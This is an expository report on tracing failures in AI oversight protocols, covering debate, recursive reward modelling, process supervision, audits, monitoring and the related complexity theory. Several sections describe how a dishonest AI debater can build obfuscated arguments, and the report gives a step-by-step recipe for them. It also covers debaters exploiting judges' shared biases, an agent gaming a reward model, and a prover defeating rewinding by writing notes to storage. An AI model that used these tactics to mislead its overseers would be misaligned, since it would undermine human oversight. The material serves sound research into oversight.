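# Tracing Failures to Their Source in AI Oversight: Debate, Recursive Reward Modelling, Process Supervision, Audits and Monitoring

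## What it means to trace a failure to its source

AI oversight means checking what an AI system produces, rewarding or correcting it, and stopping it if necessary. The person or institution responsible for this is the overseer. As AI systems take on work that people cannot easily check, overseers rely more and more on protocols, which are fixed arrangements for using some models to help people supervise others. Protocols sometimes fail by letting a wrong answer through or by teaching a model a bad habit through faulty rewards, and the overseer then has to find the cause.

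Researchers call that search failure attribution. Programmers have always done something similar when they debug. But *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the older methods assume a program's states are discrete and its parts behave in largely the same way each time. Systems built on language models work in ordinary prose and may act differently on a second run. An oversight protocol's attributability is how far its record lets an overseer correctly identify the step, component or judge that caused a failure. This report covers five protocols, whose records differ a good deal.

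### Five protocols and their records

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI agents argue in front of a judge, who can be a human or a model. Each agent sees the question and states an answer, and then they take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards each agent only for winning. In one example, about where to go on holiday, one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument, so it produces a short transcript and a verdict but leaves out most of what could be said about Alaska and Bali. If both agents argue well, the dispute narrows to a claim that the judge can check. However, debaters may be unable to find the flaw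 in a bad argument, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists as an unsolved problem.

Recursive reward modelling starts with a reward model, which learns from human feedback to score outputs. Those scores then train another model, the agent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) suggested repeating the procedure, so that an agent trained on a simpler task helps the user evaluate the next, more capable agent. For example, a user who wants an agent to write fantasy novels would have helper agents summarise the plot and check the grammar. The user judges only outcomes, and the learning algorithm has to work out which actions earned the reward. This training can leave a record of scores, human feedback and the helpers' reports at each level. A low score for a novel does not show which chapter is at fault. But the reward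 model and the agent are separate, so each can be checked for whether it follows the user's intentions, which Leike and colleagues count as an advantage.

Under process supervision, a person or a model judges each step of a piece of work, whereas outcome supervision judges only the final result. The record therefore includes a verdict on every step, which ties each rejection to a specific place in the work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Developers use labels like these to train models that score steps automatically.

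In an alignment audit, a team examines a trained model for hidden goals or harmful tendencies. The auditors question the model, search its training data if they have access, and may inspect its internal activations, the numbers its layers compute. To test an auditing method, researchers can plant a known fault in a model and see whether the auditors find it. An audit produces a written finding with evidence. The finding usually concerns the model as a whole or something in its training, and seldom a single step of one run.

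Monitoring happens while a system runs, or soon after. A person or a second model reads the trace, which is the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and tool calls, and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Some monitors also read the model's written reasoning. The trace and the alarms form the record, and its usefulness depends on what the developers chose to log. Chen and colleagues log, for every step, which component acted, the full input it received, what it produced and any raw exchange with a tool. A reader who sees only the outputs often cannot tell whether a component reasoned badly or never received the fact it needed.

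### Detection and localisation

Detection is finding out that something is wrong, and localisation is finding out where. A judge who rejects a ten-page proof without identifying the faulty step has detected an error, but the author must still search all ten pages for it.

Checking a chain of reasoning one step at a time can miss the source of an error, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*. A mistaken step can seem plausible given the steps before it and cause visible trouble only when later steps build on it. The first step that a checker rejects may then be a result of the error rather than its origin. Wang and colleagues distinguish between testing whether the preceding steps support a given step and testing whether that step can support the next one. They prove that no rule using the first test alone can always find the earliest point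 at which a chain breaks, because two chains can give identical results on that test and break in different places. Even the second test finds only where the error becomes visible, so finding where it entered requires further work.

In the logs of AI agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, the visible failure can also appear later than its cause. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish the final symptom, such as a wrong answer at the end of a run, from the step that led to it. Even a complete log is not enough to identify that step, since it may support several causal explanations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against blaming the last visible error, which "confuses detection with cause."

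An overseer also has to decide whether to look for a faulty step, component or judge. A step is one action at one point in the trace. A component is a part of the system, such as a planning agent, a search tool or a reward model, and it may act at many steps. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a test set of long agent runs, has separate fields for the responsible role and the responsible step, and the role at fault need not be the one that produced the step. A judge is in a sense also a component, but it deserves separate treatment because its mistakes let other components' mistakes through, and because the model learns from the judge's wrong verdicts during training.

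### Two definitions of the responsible step

Scoring an attribution means comparing it with a ground truth, an independently known right answer. This requires a definition of the responsible step, and two formal definitions are in use.

The counterfactual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Let $Z(\tau)=1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and $0$ if it succeeds. Take a failed run, replace the mistaken action of agent $i$ at step $t$ with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps change to suit. Call the result $\tau^{(i,t)}$. If $Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$, the mistake was a decisive error. Several mistakes may pass this test, and the definition then selects the earliest:

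$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)}\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1,\ Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0\,\}$$

Zhang and colleagues correct a mistake and then adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes the first mistake the decisive error, because correcting any mistake would make the run succeed if every later action were also made correct. Liao and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the rest of the run "unfold" from the corrected step.

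Chen and colleagues use a recoverability-aware definition instead. Let $T_{\le t}$ be the run up to and including step $t$, let $C(T_{\le t})$ be the set of feasible ways in which it could continue, and let $\Omega=1$ mean success. The responsible step is the earliest one after which every feasible continuation fails:

$$t^*=\min\{\,t : \Omega(T_{\le t}\oplus T')=0 \ \text{ for all } T'\in C(T_{\le t})\,\}$$

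The symbol $\oplus$ joins the two parts of the run. In words, we look for the moment when the last real chance of rescue disappeared.

A small example shows how the two come apart. Suppose a user asks how long a 12-mile walk takes at 5 kilometres per hour.

| Step | Component | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the distance in kilometres, then the time |
| 2 | Calculator | Converts 12 miles to 7.5 km (the right figure is 19.3 km) |
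| 3 | Calculator | Divides 7.5 by 5 and gets 1.5 hours |
| 4 | Verifier | Approves the result, although its job is to catch such errors |
| 5 | Reporter | Sends "1.5 hours" to the user |

If the conversion at step 2 were correct, the user would get the right answer, about 3.9 hours, so step 2 is a decisive error. Step 4 is also a decisive error, because a verifier that rejected the figure would have sent the calculator back to redo it. Since both steps pass the counterfactual test, the earliest-error rule selects step 2. Under the recoverability-aware definition, the run can still be recovered after steps 2 and 3, because in one feasible continuation the verifier catches the error. After step 4 no component is left to check the figure, so step 4 is the responsible step and the verifier is the responsible component. Chen and colleagues give a nearly identical example, with an invented fact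 instead of a wrong conversion.

If there were no verifier, both definitions would select step 2. The recoverability-aware answer therefore depends on how the system divides its duties, which is also its weakness. The reporter at step 5 might happen to notice that nobody walks 12 miles in an hour and a half. If that counts as a feasible correction, failure was not inevitable until the answer was sent. Chen and colleagues rule this out by asking which component was explicitly responsible for checking, but that condition appears in their prose and not in their formula, so a human annotator has to apply it. Experts often disagree on the responsible step, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a single failed run can have several valid attributions.

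The counterfactual definition never attributes a failure to a judge who passed work containing a decisive error. Because the judge acts after the work is done, the earliest-error rule selects the work instead. An overseer who used only this definition could run a useless verifier for years without ever tracing a failure to it.

Some definitions fall in between. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the "first unrecoverable failure", which suggests that the agent could not recover, but its annotators marked the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. The difference matters in the walking example, where nobody recovered from step 2 although the verifier could have made recovery possible. The choice of wording can change the answer by many steps. In one real run, Zhang and colleagues' data set marks step 3, where a web-browsing agent failed to open some documents,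 while Barke and colleagues mark step 33. By then the coordinating agent had worked around the first problem by switching to a file-reading agent, which tried to open a file at a path that did not exist.

### What each answer is good for

Step 2 is the natural place to start a repair, because giving the calculator a proper conversion tool removes this failure. *DCFA* (2026) argues more generally that the decisive error is the most useful point for repairing a failed task, more useful than a list of everything that went wrong. Knowing that step 2 was at fault also helps with retraining, because a developer can penalise the conversion and leave step 3 alone, since dividing 7.5 by 5 does give 1.5. A penalty on the final answer alone does not distinguish between the two steps.

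Naming the verifier gives the developer a missed case on which to retrain it. It is also closer to what people usually mean by accountability, which is identifying who failed to carry out a duty. A developer who repairs only the calculator still has a verifier that approves wrong figures, and the next wrong figure may be a price or a date. The mathematics does not require keeping only one decisive error. For an overseer, as opposed to someone building a benchmark, it seems better to keep both the calculator's error and the verifier's.

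### Scoring an attribution

Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the exact step at fault, and agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right agent. If a method picks step 3 in the walking example and the ground truth is step 2, it has the wrong step but the right agent, because the calculator acted at both steps. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, therefore call agent accuracy the coarser measure. In their tests on the longer logs of Zhang and colleagues' data set, Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36% of the time. Some studies also report step accuracy with a tolerance, which accepts an answer within a few steps of the true one. All these scores depend on how the ground truth is defined, so a method that picks step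 4 would be marked wrong under one definition and right under the other.

Neither measure covers a verdict that is correct for the wrong reason. Suppose the verifier had rejected the walking time because it wasn't in minutes. This counts as successful detection, because the verifier rejected a wrong answer, but not as successful attribution, because the calculator would return "90 minutes" and the wrong distance would remain. An overseer also can't count on such a verifier to reject the next wrong answer. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go unnoticed in models that check scientific claims against evidence. In the usual benchmarks, the false part of a claim is also its most prominent part, so a model that checks only that part gives the same verdicts as one that checks everything. When the researchers moved the falsehood to a less prominent part,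 every model's accuracy fell. Gemini 3.0 Flash's rejection rate for false claims about charts fell from 87% to 61%.

Most research on oversight protocols scores only the verdict. Recchia and colleagues found that existing work had largely examined whether judges reach the right yes-or-no decision, and had paid far less attention to whether judges identify the real flaw when they reject a bad solution. The main exception they name is work on process supervision. The broad set of debate experiments that Kenton and colleagues published in 2024 included marked error locations in only one data set, which was synthetic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate gives a weak judge a better reward label, which also concerns verdicts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares debate, recursive reward modelling and step-scoring models, and concludes that it is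 too early to rank them for agents in production use.

Researchers do not yet measure attributability as a standard property of oversight protocols. Step accuracy and agent accuracy come close, but researchers mostly use them to compare methods of reading a log, whereas attributability concerns the record itself. Measuring it would mean keeping the reader the same and varying the record. Chen and colleagues did this on a small scale by giving the same attribution methods fuller and thinner versions of the same agent logs, and the methods made better attributions with the fuller logs. Comparing debate transcripts, reward scores, step labels, audit findings and monitoring traces this way would require failures with known causes in all five settings. For now, the comparison has to rest largely on inference from separate experiments.

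## Theorems on finding a false step in a debate

Most of the precise claims about locating errors come from complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much computation problems require. The theorems show when a weak judge can find a false step in the work of stronger parties, and how many questions the search takes. They describe idealised debaters and judges, so they cannot show how any real system behaves.

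### Disputes about a computation

In the easiest case, which involves no argument, a client with a small computer pays two servers to run the same long program, and the servers return different results. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) shows how the client, acting as a referee, can learn which result is right without running the program, as long as one server is honest.

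Both servers began in the same state and ended in different ones, so there must be a step that they entered in the same state and left in different ones. The referee asks each server for its state at the halfway point. If the states match, the second half contains such a step; otherwise, the first half does. The referee repeats this on the half that contains the step, narrowing a million steps to one in 20 rounds, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. The servers send hashes, which are short fingerprints of their states, so that the messages stay small and neither server can change its account later. Finally, the referee carries out the one remaining step to see which server got it wrong.

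*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural network training, where a single state can fill many gigabytes. Each server sends a batch of hashes from points spread across the training run, and the referee finds the first interval in which they diverge, rather than halving the run. The servers then rerun that interval and send hashes from more closely spaced points. At 100 hashes a round, three rounds would narrow a million training steps to one. A second phase narrows the dispute from that step to one operator, such as a matrix multiplication, which the referee can recompute with about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

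This works only if honest servers produce exactly the same bits. Computers round as they add, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ slightly, and different graphics chips add in different orders. A referee who ignored this could blame an honest server for a rounding difference. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order of operations. On an A100, a widely used data-centre chip, the library slowed a billion-parameter language model by roughly 60%, and on an older chip training took more than four times as long.

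Refereed delegation comes close to perfect attribution because the record identifies the false step and the party that made it. But if both servers return the same wrong result, there is no dispute, so the referee never checks the computation. The method also counts only departures from the agreed program as errors, so it can't detect flaws in the program itself. For example, two servers that correctly run a program that trains a model on a badly designed reward will agree at every step.

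### Debate as a walk down a tree

Questions that call for debate have no agreed program. One debater, the prover, defends an answer by breaking it into sub-claims that together support it. The other debater, the opponent, picks a sub-claim to dispute. The prover then breaks that one down, and they continue until they reach a claim small enough for a human to judge directly. If each claim rests on 99 others and the debate goes down three levels, the full tree has $99^3 = 970{,}299$ claims at the bottom, called leaves, and the judge looks at only one of them.

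*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. The prover has written a large change to a program, and the opponent objects that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The prover traces through the function to defend it. The opponent disputes one line of the trace, a call to a library. The prover cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the production system runs a different version. A human can check the version number in a minute without understanding the rest of the code. If the opponent is right, the overseer also learns from the debate where the fault is.

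Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper included a theorem about such walks. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, because at every level the opponent has to know which sub-claim is false. In refereed delegation, finding this out takes almost no work because the referee just compares two records of the same computation, but a debate has no second record, so the opponent has to find the flaw by thinking.

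### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued before human judges, often about physics problems. At first, debaters defending a wrong answer dodged questions, or made an ambiguous statement and chose its meaning afterwards. New rules dealt with most of this. One rule, designed for AI debaters, saves a copy of a debater at each statement so that the other side can later ask the copy what the statement meant. But even after all the changes, a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that nobody could find.

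This is an obfuscated argument. The opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps from a sound argument of its own, but cannot tell which step is false. The rules of a recursive debate reward only an opponent who can localise the error. This one can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being false, and a dishonest opponent facing a long, correct argument can say the same. Inspecting a few steps does little to help the judge tell the two cases apart, because nearly every step in the obfuscated argument is true. If one step in 1,000 is false, ten random checks will find it 1% of the time.

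Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has published. The debate is over whether it has any prime factors (presumably other than itself). The honest debater points out that the number fails a standard primality test and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater chooses some number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above $X$. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which could factor the number by asking about one $X$ after another, halving the range each time. About a thousand answers would pin down the smaller factor. A referee uses the same halving procedure on two servers, but here nobody can supply the answers.

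They do not think that this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain to the judge that checking the proof of the prime test is far easier than factoring, so that a failure to find a mistake in that proof is real evidence that there is none. A judge could also refuse arguments of the dishonest debater's type. What worried them was that less conspicuous arguments can have the same structure, and they gave a recipe for building one:

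1. Take the answer to be defended, which may or may not be true.
2. Choose a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. It should be substantial enough to support the answer, and it should sound like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Repeat many times.

After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected false but plausible premises that imply almost any conclusion. The debater does not need to know which premises are false. If ten premises are independent and each is 50% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand.

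Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they could not tell which half contained the mistake at the early branches of the trees. Their evidence consists of worked examples, and they say the tactic's value is less clear in free-form debate, where a dishonest debater has many other tricks. The honest arguments they wrote for comparison were not much more reassuring, since one had about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident at the leaves to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

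### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the prover write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras developed this idea in 2024 as doubly-efficient debate. It needs very little human judgement, but the prover still has to produce the full argument tree. For the software example, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

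Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, keeps the walk down the tree and changes the opponent's job. The opponent, now called the estimator, no longer has to say which sub-claim is false. A round goes as follows:

1. The prover breaks the current claim into sub-claims.
2. The estimator assigns each sub-claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says in which direction it is wrong.
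4. The debate moves to that sub-claim.

It is now the prover who must find a flaw in the estimator's numbers. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

Suppose an argument holds only if all 100 of its sub-claims are true, and exactly one is false, though neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each sub-claim a probability of 99%. At 99% each, the expected number of false sub-claims is one, so these probabilities are compatible with a false conclusion. The prover cannot name a sub-claim for which 99% is badly wrong, so it loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than the prover does.

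The same estimator would also defeat an honest prover whose 100 sub-claims are all true. Each sub-claim's true probability is 100%, and the estimator's error of one percentage point is too small for the prover to exploit. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims. A prover who can give a stable argument with solvable sub-claims wins against any estimator. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable. The protocol cannot distinguish correct unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, treat the result in such cases as no answer, and point out that instability then reduces usefulness without producing false outputs.

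The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the 2025 version of the main theorem. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, the chance that a sub-claim is true given the answers to others, whereas the corrected one uses the probability of each sub-claim by itself. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the six authors, joined the work after finding and fixing the mistake.

The protocol is less useful to an overseer who wants to trace a failure than the debate in the software example was. When the estimator defeats an obfuscated argument, the record contains a correct verdict and 100 probabilities of 99%, but the false step is no easier to find.

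### Debate with bounded sensitivity

Two of those three authors led the work on the next protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler game for the same class of problems and recovers some of the lost localisation. The prover again breaks a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The opponent first checks whether the argument is too fragile, and if it is, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that depend only on the shape of the argument, and the debate moves to it. The opponent does not need to know whether any sub-claim is true.

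In their example, an AI agent doing social science research claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified. Everyone has agreed to accept the claim if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. The prover asserts that two thirds of them, 66, meet this condition. If the main claim is false, at most 49 papers meet it, so at least 17 of the 66 assertions are false. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random therefore picks a false one with probability at least $17/66$, slightly more than one in four.

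Fractional block sensitivity extends this reasoning to any rule for combining sub-claims. Call a set $B$ of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing the prover's answers on all of $B$ would reverse the conclusion. Give each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity $\rho$ is the smallest overall weight that achieves this:

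$$\rho=\min\Big\{\sum_i t_i \;:\; t_i\ge 0,\ \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every sensitive block } B\Big\}$$

The opponent picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If the conclusion is false, correcting all the prover's false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block and have a total weight of at least 1. The opponent therefore picks a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho$. In the example, the best weights are $1/17$ for each of the 66 papers, which gives $\rho = 66/17 \approx 3.9$. Li and colleagues use the fractions two thirds and one sixth instead of whole papers, and get 4.

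When the opponent hits a false sub-claim, the prover must defend it one level down, and the argument repeats. After $d$ levels the debate reaches a false leaf with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, and there the judge contradicts the prover. At sensitivity 4 and depth 3, that is at least $1/64$ per run. The overseer can repeat the debate with fresh random choices, and needs

$$1-\left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^n \ge 0.99 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge 293$$

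runs to catch a wrong answer with 99% confidence. Each run asks the judge one question, so 293 judgements replace an inspection of 970,299 leaves. The saving depends entirely on the argument having room for error, as the same calculation shows for more fragile ones.

| Form of the argument at every level | Sensitivity | Guaranteed chance of a catch per run, depth 3 | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
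| Majority of 99, with 66 asserted true | 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| Majority of 99, with 50 asserted true | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

In the last case, reading every leaf would take less work. The rules avoid this by capping the sensitivity, so under a cap of 4, a prover who claims that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption would lose. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable when the evidence rests on imprecise human judgement.

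They also improve on the earlier guarantees, under which an estimator's winning strategy in prover-estimator debate may depend on which prover the estimator faces and wins only on average over questions. The random choice described here works against every prover and on each individual question.

What the overseer learns from a loss depends on how the prover lost. A prover who loses at a leaf has asserted something the judge finds false, so the record contains a located error, but only one of several. In the example, at least 17 top-level assertions are false, and correcting one would leave 65 papers in favour and the wrong conclusion intact. So in a stable argument, no single sub-claim is a decisive error as Zhang and colleagues define it. The overseer sees a sample of the errors, which is enough to reject the answer and begin repairs but not to finish them. If the prover loses because its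 argument was too fragile, the record contains no false claim.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every level of the tree has sensitivity at least $\rho$, a checker that errs with probability at most $\delta$ must ask the judge at least $(1-2\delta)\rho^d$ questions. For sensitivity 4, depth 3 and a 1% error rate, the minimum is 63 questions, and the protocol uses 293. Both figures grow in proportion to $\rho^d$, and the protocol is optimal in this sense. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and has an honest opponent's help. For any checker that asks fewer questions, there is a set of leaves that it rarely asks about and whose answers, if reversed, would reverse the conclusion. The checker would therefore usually see the same evidence whether or not those answers were reversed.

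The bound assumes that the judge is a black box, whose judgements can be learned only by asking for them, and that no two leaves pose the same question. Classical results in complexity theory avoid black-box bounds by using the internal structure of the function they query. Li and colleagues think this implausible for human judgement, because it would mean reading the "code" by which a person decides. They leave open whether relaxing the black-box assumption less drastically would work, or whether an opponent as capable as the prover could exploit the prover's limits.

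### Checking an answer without looking for the error

All these debates need at least one honest debater. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, remove that requirement by using the overseer's control of the machine on which the model runs. The overseer can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question, which would be impossible with a human debater. The model will have no memory of the first question. They call this protocol a rewindable interactive proof.

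A single prover carries out a long computation that relies on many judgements, then commits to an encoded record of every judgement it claims to have used and every step it took. The verifier reads a few positions in this record to check that the steps fit together, resetting the prover before each question so that no answer can depend on the others. The verifier then samples some of the claimed judgements and asks the real judge the same questions. The computation must be robust, meaning that its output would stay the same if up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judgements changed. A wrong output therefore requires more than that fraction of the claimed judgements to be false, and random sampling can find one. If 30% are false, the chance that 80 samples miss them all is less than one in a trillion.

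To measure how much computation verification takes, Guan and colleagues used a simple image classifier as the judge. It guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels, and the full computation takes a majority vote over many such guesses. At the largest size, the full computation involved about 67 million judgements, while the verifier typically needed about 76. The verifier took 12% of the time needed to run the vote directly, and they expect a larger saving when each judgement takes more computation.

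The protocol is meant to establish whether the output is right, and it ends in acceptance or rejection. A rejection identifies one false claim if the judge contradicts a sampled judgement, but a rejection based on a failed consistency check may not be traceable to any particular step. The guarantee no longer holds if the prover can write notes to storage that the verifier does not rewind. This matters for AI agents because they can usually write to files.

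Debate and rewindable proofs rely on much the same robustness in the argument. Li and colleagues show that this kind of robustness implies a sensitivity of at most about $1/\varepsilon$. Rewinding may be the better choice for an overseer who only has to decide whether to accept an output, because it does not depend on finding an honest opponent. A debate's path to a false leaf is more useful for repairing the system that produced the output.

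### When the judge can be wrong

The debate theorems treat a leaf as true if and only if the judge says it is, so the judge can never be the component at fault. Buhl and colleagues explicitly assume in their safety case that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge.

Suppose an honest prover has a correct answer, and the judge misjudges 1% of the leaves its debates reach. Over 293 runs, the chance of at least one wrongful loss is $1-0.99^{293}$, or about 95%. An overseer who rejected answers after a single loss would therefore reject nearly every correct one, and the false step on record would be a true claim. Counting losses would help, but a wrong answer may lose as few as 1.6% of its runs, and distinguishing 1.6% from 1% takes thousands of runs.

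In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposed a way to build such errors into the game. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The opponent may choose a rule that marks up to that fraction of questions. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, the opponent can replace the judge's answer with any answer it likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the prover wins exactly when it has an argument that would survive any such set of errors. The marks would show which judgements the opponent disputes, but not which are wrong, because a dishonest opponent would mark correct judgements too.

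Irving points out that this proposal refers to a fraction of questions without specifying the population they are drawn from. People might err on very few of the questions they normally meet but on most of the strange ones to which trained debaters steer them. The assumption has to hold for the questions that debates produce, which can be observed only after the debaters have been trained.

Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ when many of the questions have no independent answer for comparison. Irving replied that larger teams with more time can sometimes supply better answers. Where they can't, he suggested, developers might raise $\varepsilon$ until the protocol stops being useful and then lower it slightly. He did not find that option very attractive. It bases the safety margin on how high $\varepsilon$ can go while the protocol remains useful,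 rather than on how often people are wrong.

A judge may also be weak on every question, rather than wrong on a few. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses a debate in which the two models always end in disagreement, so the verdict depends on the judge's ability to choose between them. As that ability shrinks, accuracy falls to about that of a coin toss. Letting the models try to resolve their disagreement first gives a better bound when the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence is well calibrated. But if the models agree on a wrong answer, there is no dispute to investigate.

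Another approach is to use several judges. Voudouris, Witte and Akata discussed juries in a 2026 paper on judge hacking, in which debaters win by exploiting a judge's mistakes. As *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports, they asked whether diversity, deliberation and weighting votes by confidence would make a jury more reliable, and predicted that a majority vote would preserve any bias that the judges share. The arithmetic of voting supports the prediction. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of the error for $K$ judges, each with error rate $e$ and with an average correlation $r$ between their errors, as proportional to

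$$\frac{e(1-e)}{K}\,\bigl[1+(K-1)r\bigr]$$

Seven judges with independent errors cut the variance to a seventh. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they cut it only to 57%, and no number of judges can bring it below half. The best three-judge jury in that study, made up of small language models, was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points better than its best single judge.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* includes an early test of the jury ideas. The researchers gave AI judges true or false background beliefs and let panels discuss a debate before voting. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. In panels made up of copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, a drop that could be due to chance. Judges in the minority on these panels gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Enlarging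 a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably change final accuracy. The diverse panels varied both models and personas, so the cause of their improvement is unclear.

The researchers in that experiment also fixed the debaters' positions in advance, whereas Voudouris and colleagues are concerned with the worst claims a debater could reach. A debater trained to win would have reason to look for questions on which the whole jury is wrong. Those failures are also the hardest to trace to the judges, because when all the judges share the same bias, the vote is unanimous and gives no sign that anything needs checking. A split vote shows that at least one judge has made a mistake, and an overseer can go back to that leaf to find out which one.

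## How errors pass between levels in recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling leaves mostly scores, whereas a debate leaves a transcript that an overseer can search for the claim that decided the result. Several people and models contribute to a score before it reaches the model in training, and any of them may have made a mistake. When Leike and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, they listed "whether errors accumulate" from level to level as an important open question. To repair a failure, an overseer also needs to know at which level the error began.

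### How one level trains the next

The first agent, $A_1$, learns a task that people can judge unaided, so its reward model needs only their ratings. At every later level $k$ the work is harder to judge, so the previous agent helps:

1. Agent $A_k$ produces a piece of work.
2. Agent $A_{k-1}$ assists the people who evaluate it, for example by summarising it or checking one part.
3. The people give a rating.
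4. A reward model learns to predict ratings of this kind.
5. Reinforcement learning trains $A_k$ to earn high scores from the reward model, and $A_k$ can then assist at level $k+1$.

In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper. Its helper reviews the paper, checking whether the experiments were sound and whether the text reflects the results. Reviewing is usually easier than research, and the scheme depends on evaluation being easier than the task at every level.

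The reward model in step 4 saves labour, because reinforcement learning needs far more attempts than people could rate. However, it gives the agent only a number, without the helper's report or whatever reasons the person who read it had for the rating.

### What the score leaves out

Suppose the paper-writing agent learns to leave out inconvenient data, and the reward model keeps giving its papers 0.9 out of 1. The error could have begun in at least four places:

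| Source of the error | What happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Missed the omitted data | An expert's review of the same paper |
| Human | Read about the omission in the helper's report and gave a high rating anyway | The report and the rating, side by side |
| Reward model | Learned from sound ratings that polished papers score well | A fresh human rating of this paper |
| Lower level | Rewarded the helper for short reviews, so that it stopped checking data | The ratings and scores used to train the helper |

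Each check in the last column requires information beyond the score. A developer who discarded the helper's reports after training could no longer tell the first two cases apart. The fourth case looks like the first until someone examines how the helper was trained, and correcting only the helper's review of this paper would leave the cause in place.

Sometimes a failure occurs even though no report or rating is wrong. Leike and colleagues point out that the list of things to evaluate has to be exhaustive, because the new agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. If nobody thought to ask about omitted data, the helper's report, the human's rating and the reward model may all be correct, and the fault lies in the list. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and another look for gaps in it. That would not help with an obfuscated argument, because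 the helpers cannot find the false step either.

Keeping the reward model separate from the agent makes it easier to tell which of them failed when the true score is known. Leike and colleagues reproduce results from Atari games, where the game supplies that score. In one case, an agent trained against a fixed reward model earned more and more predicted reward while its game score collapsed, which points to the reward model as the source of the failure. If the reward model had tracked the game score well and the agent had still played badly, the agent's training would have been the likelier cause. Both diagnoses need a true score, but people use recursive reward modelling for tasks that do not have one.

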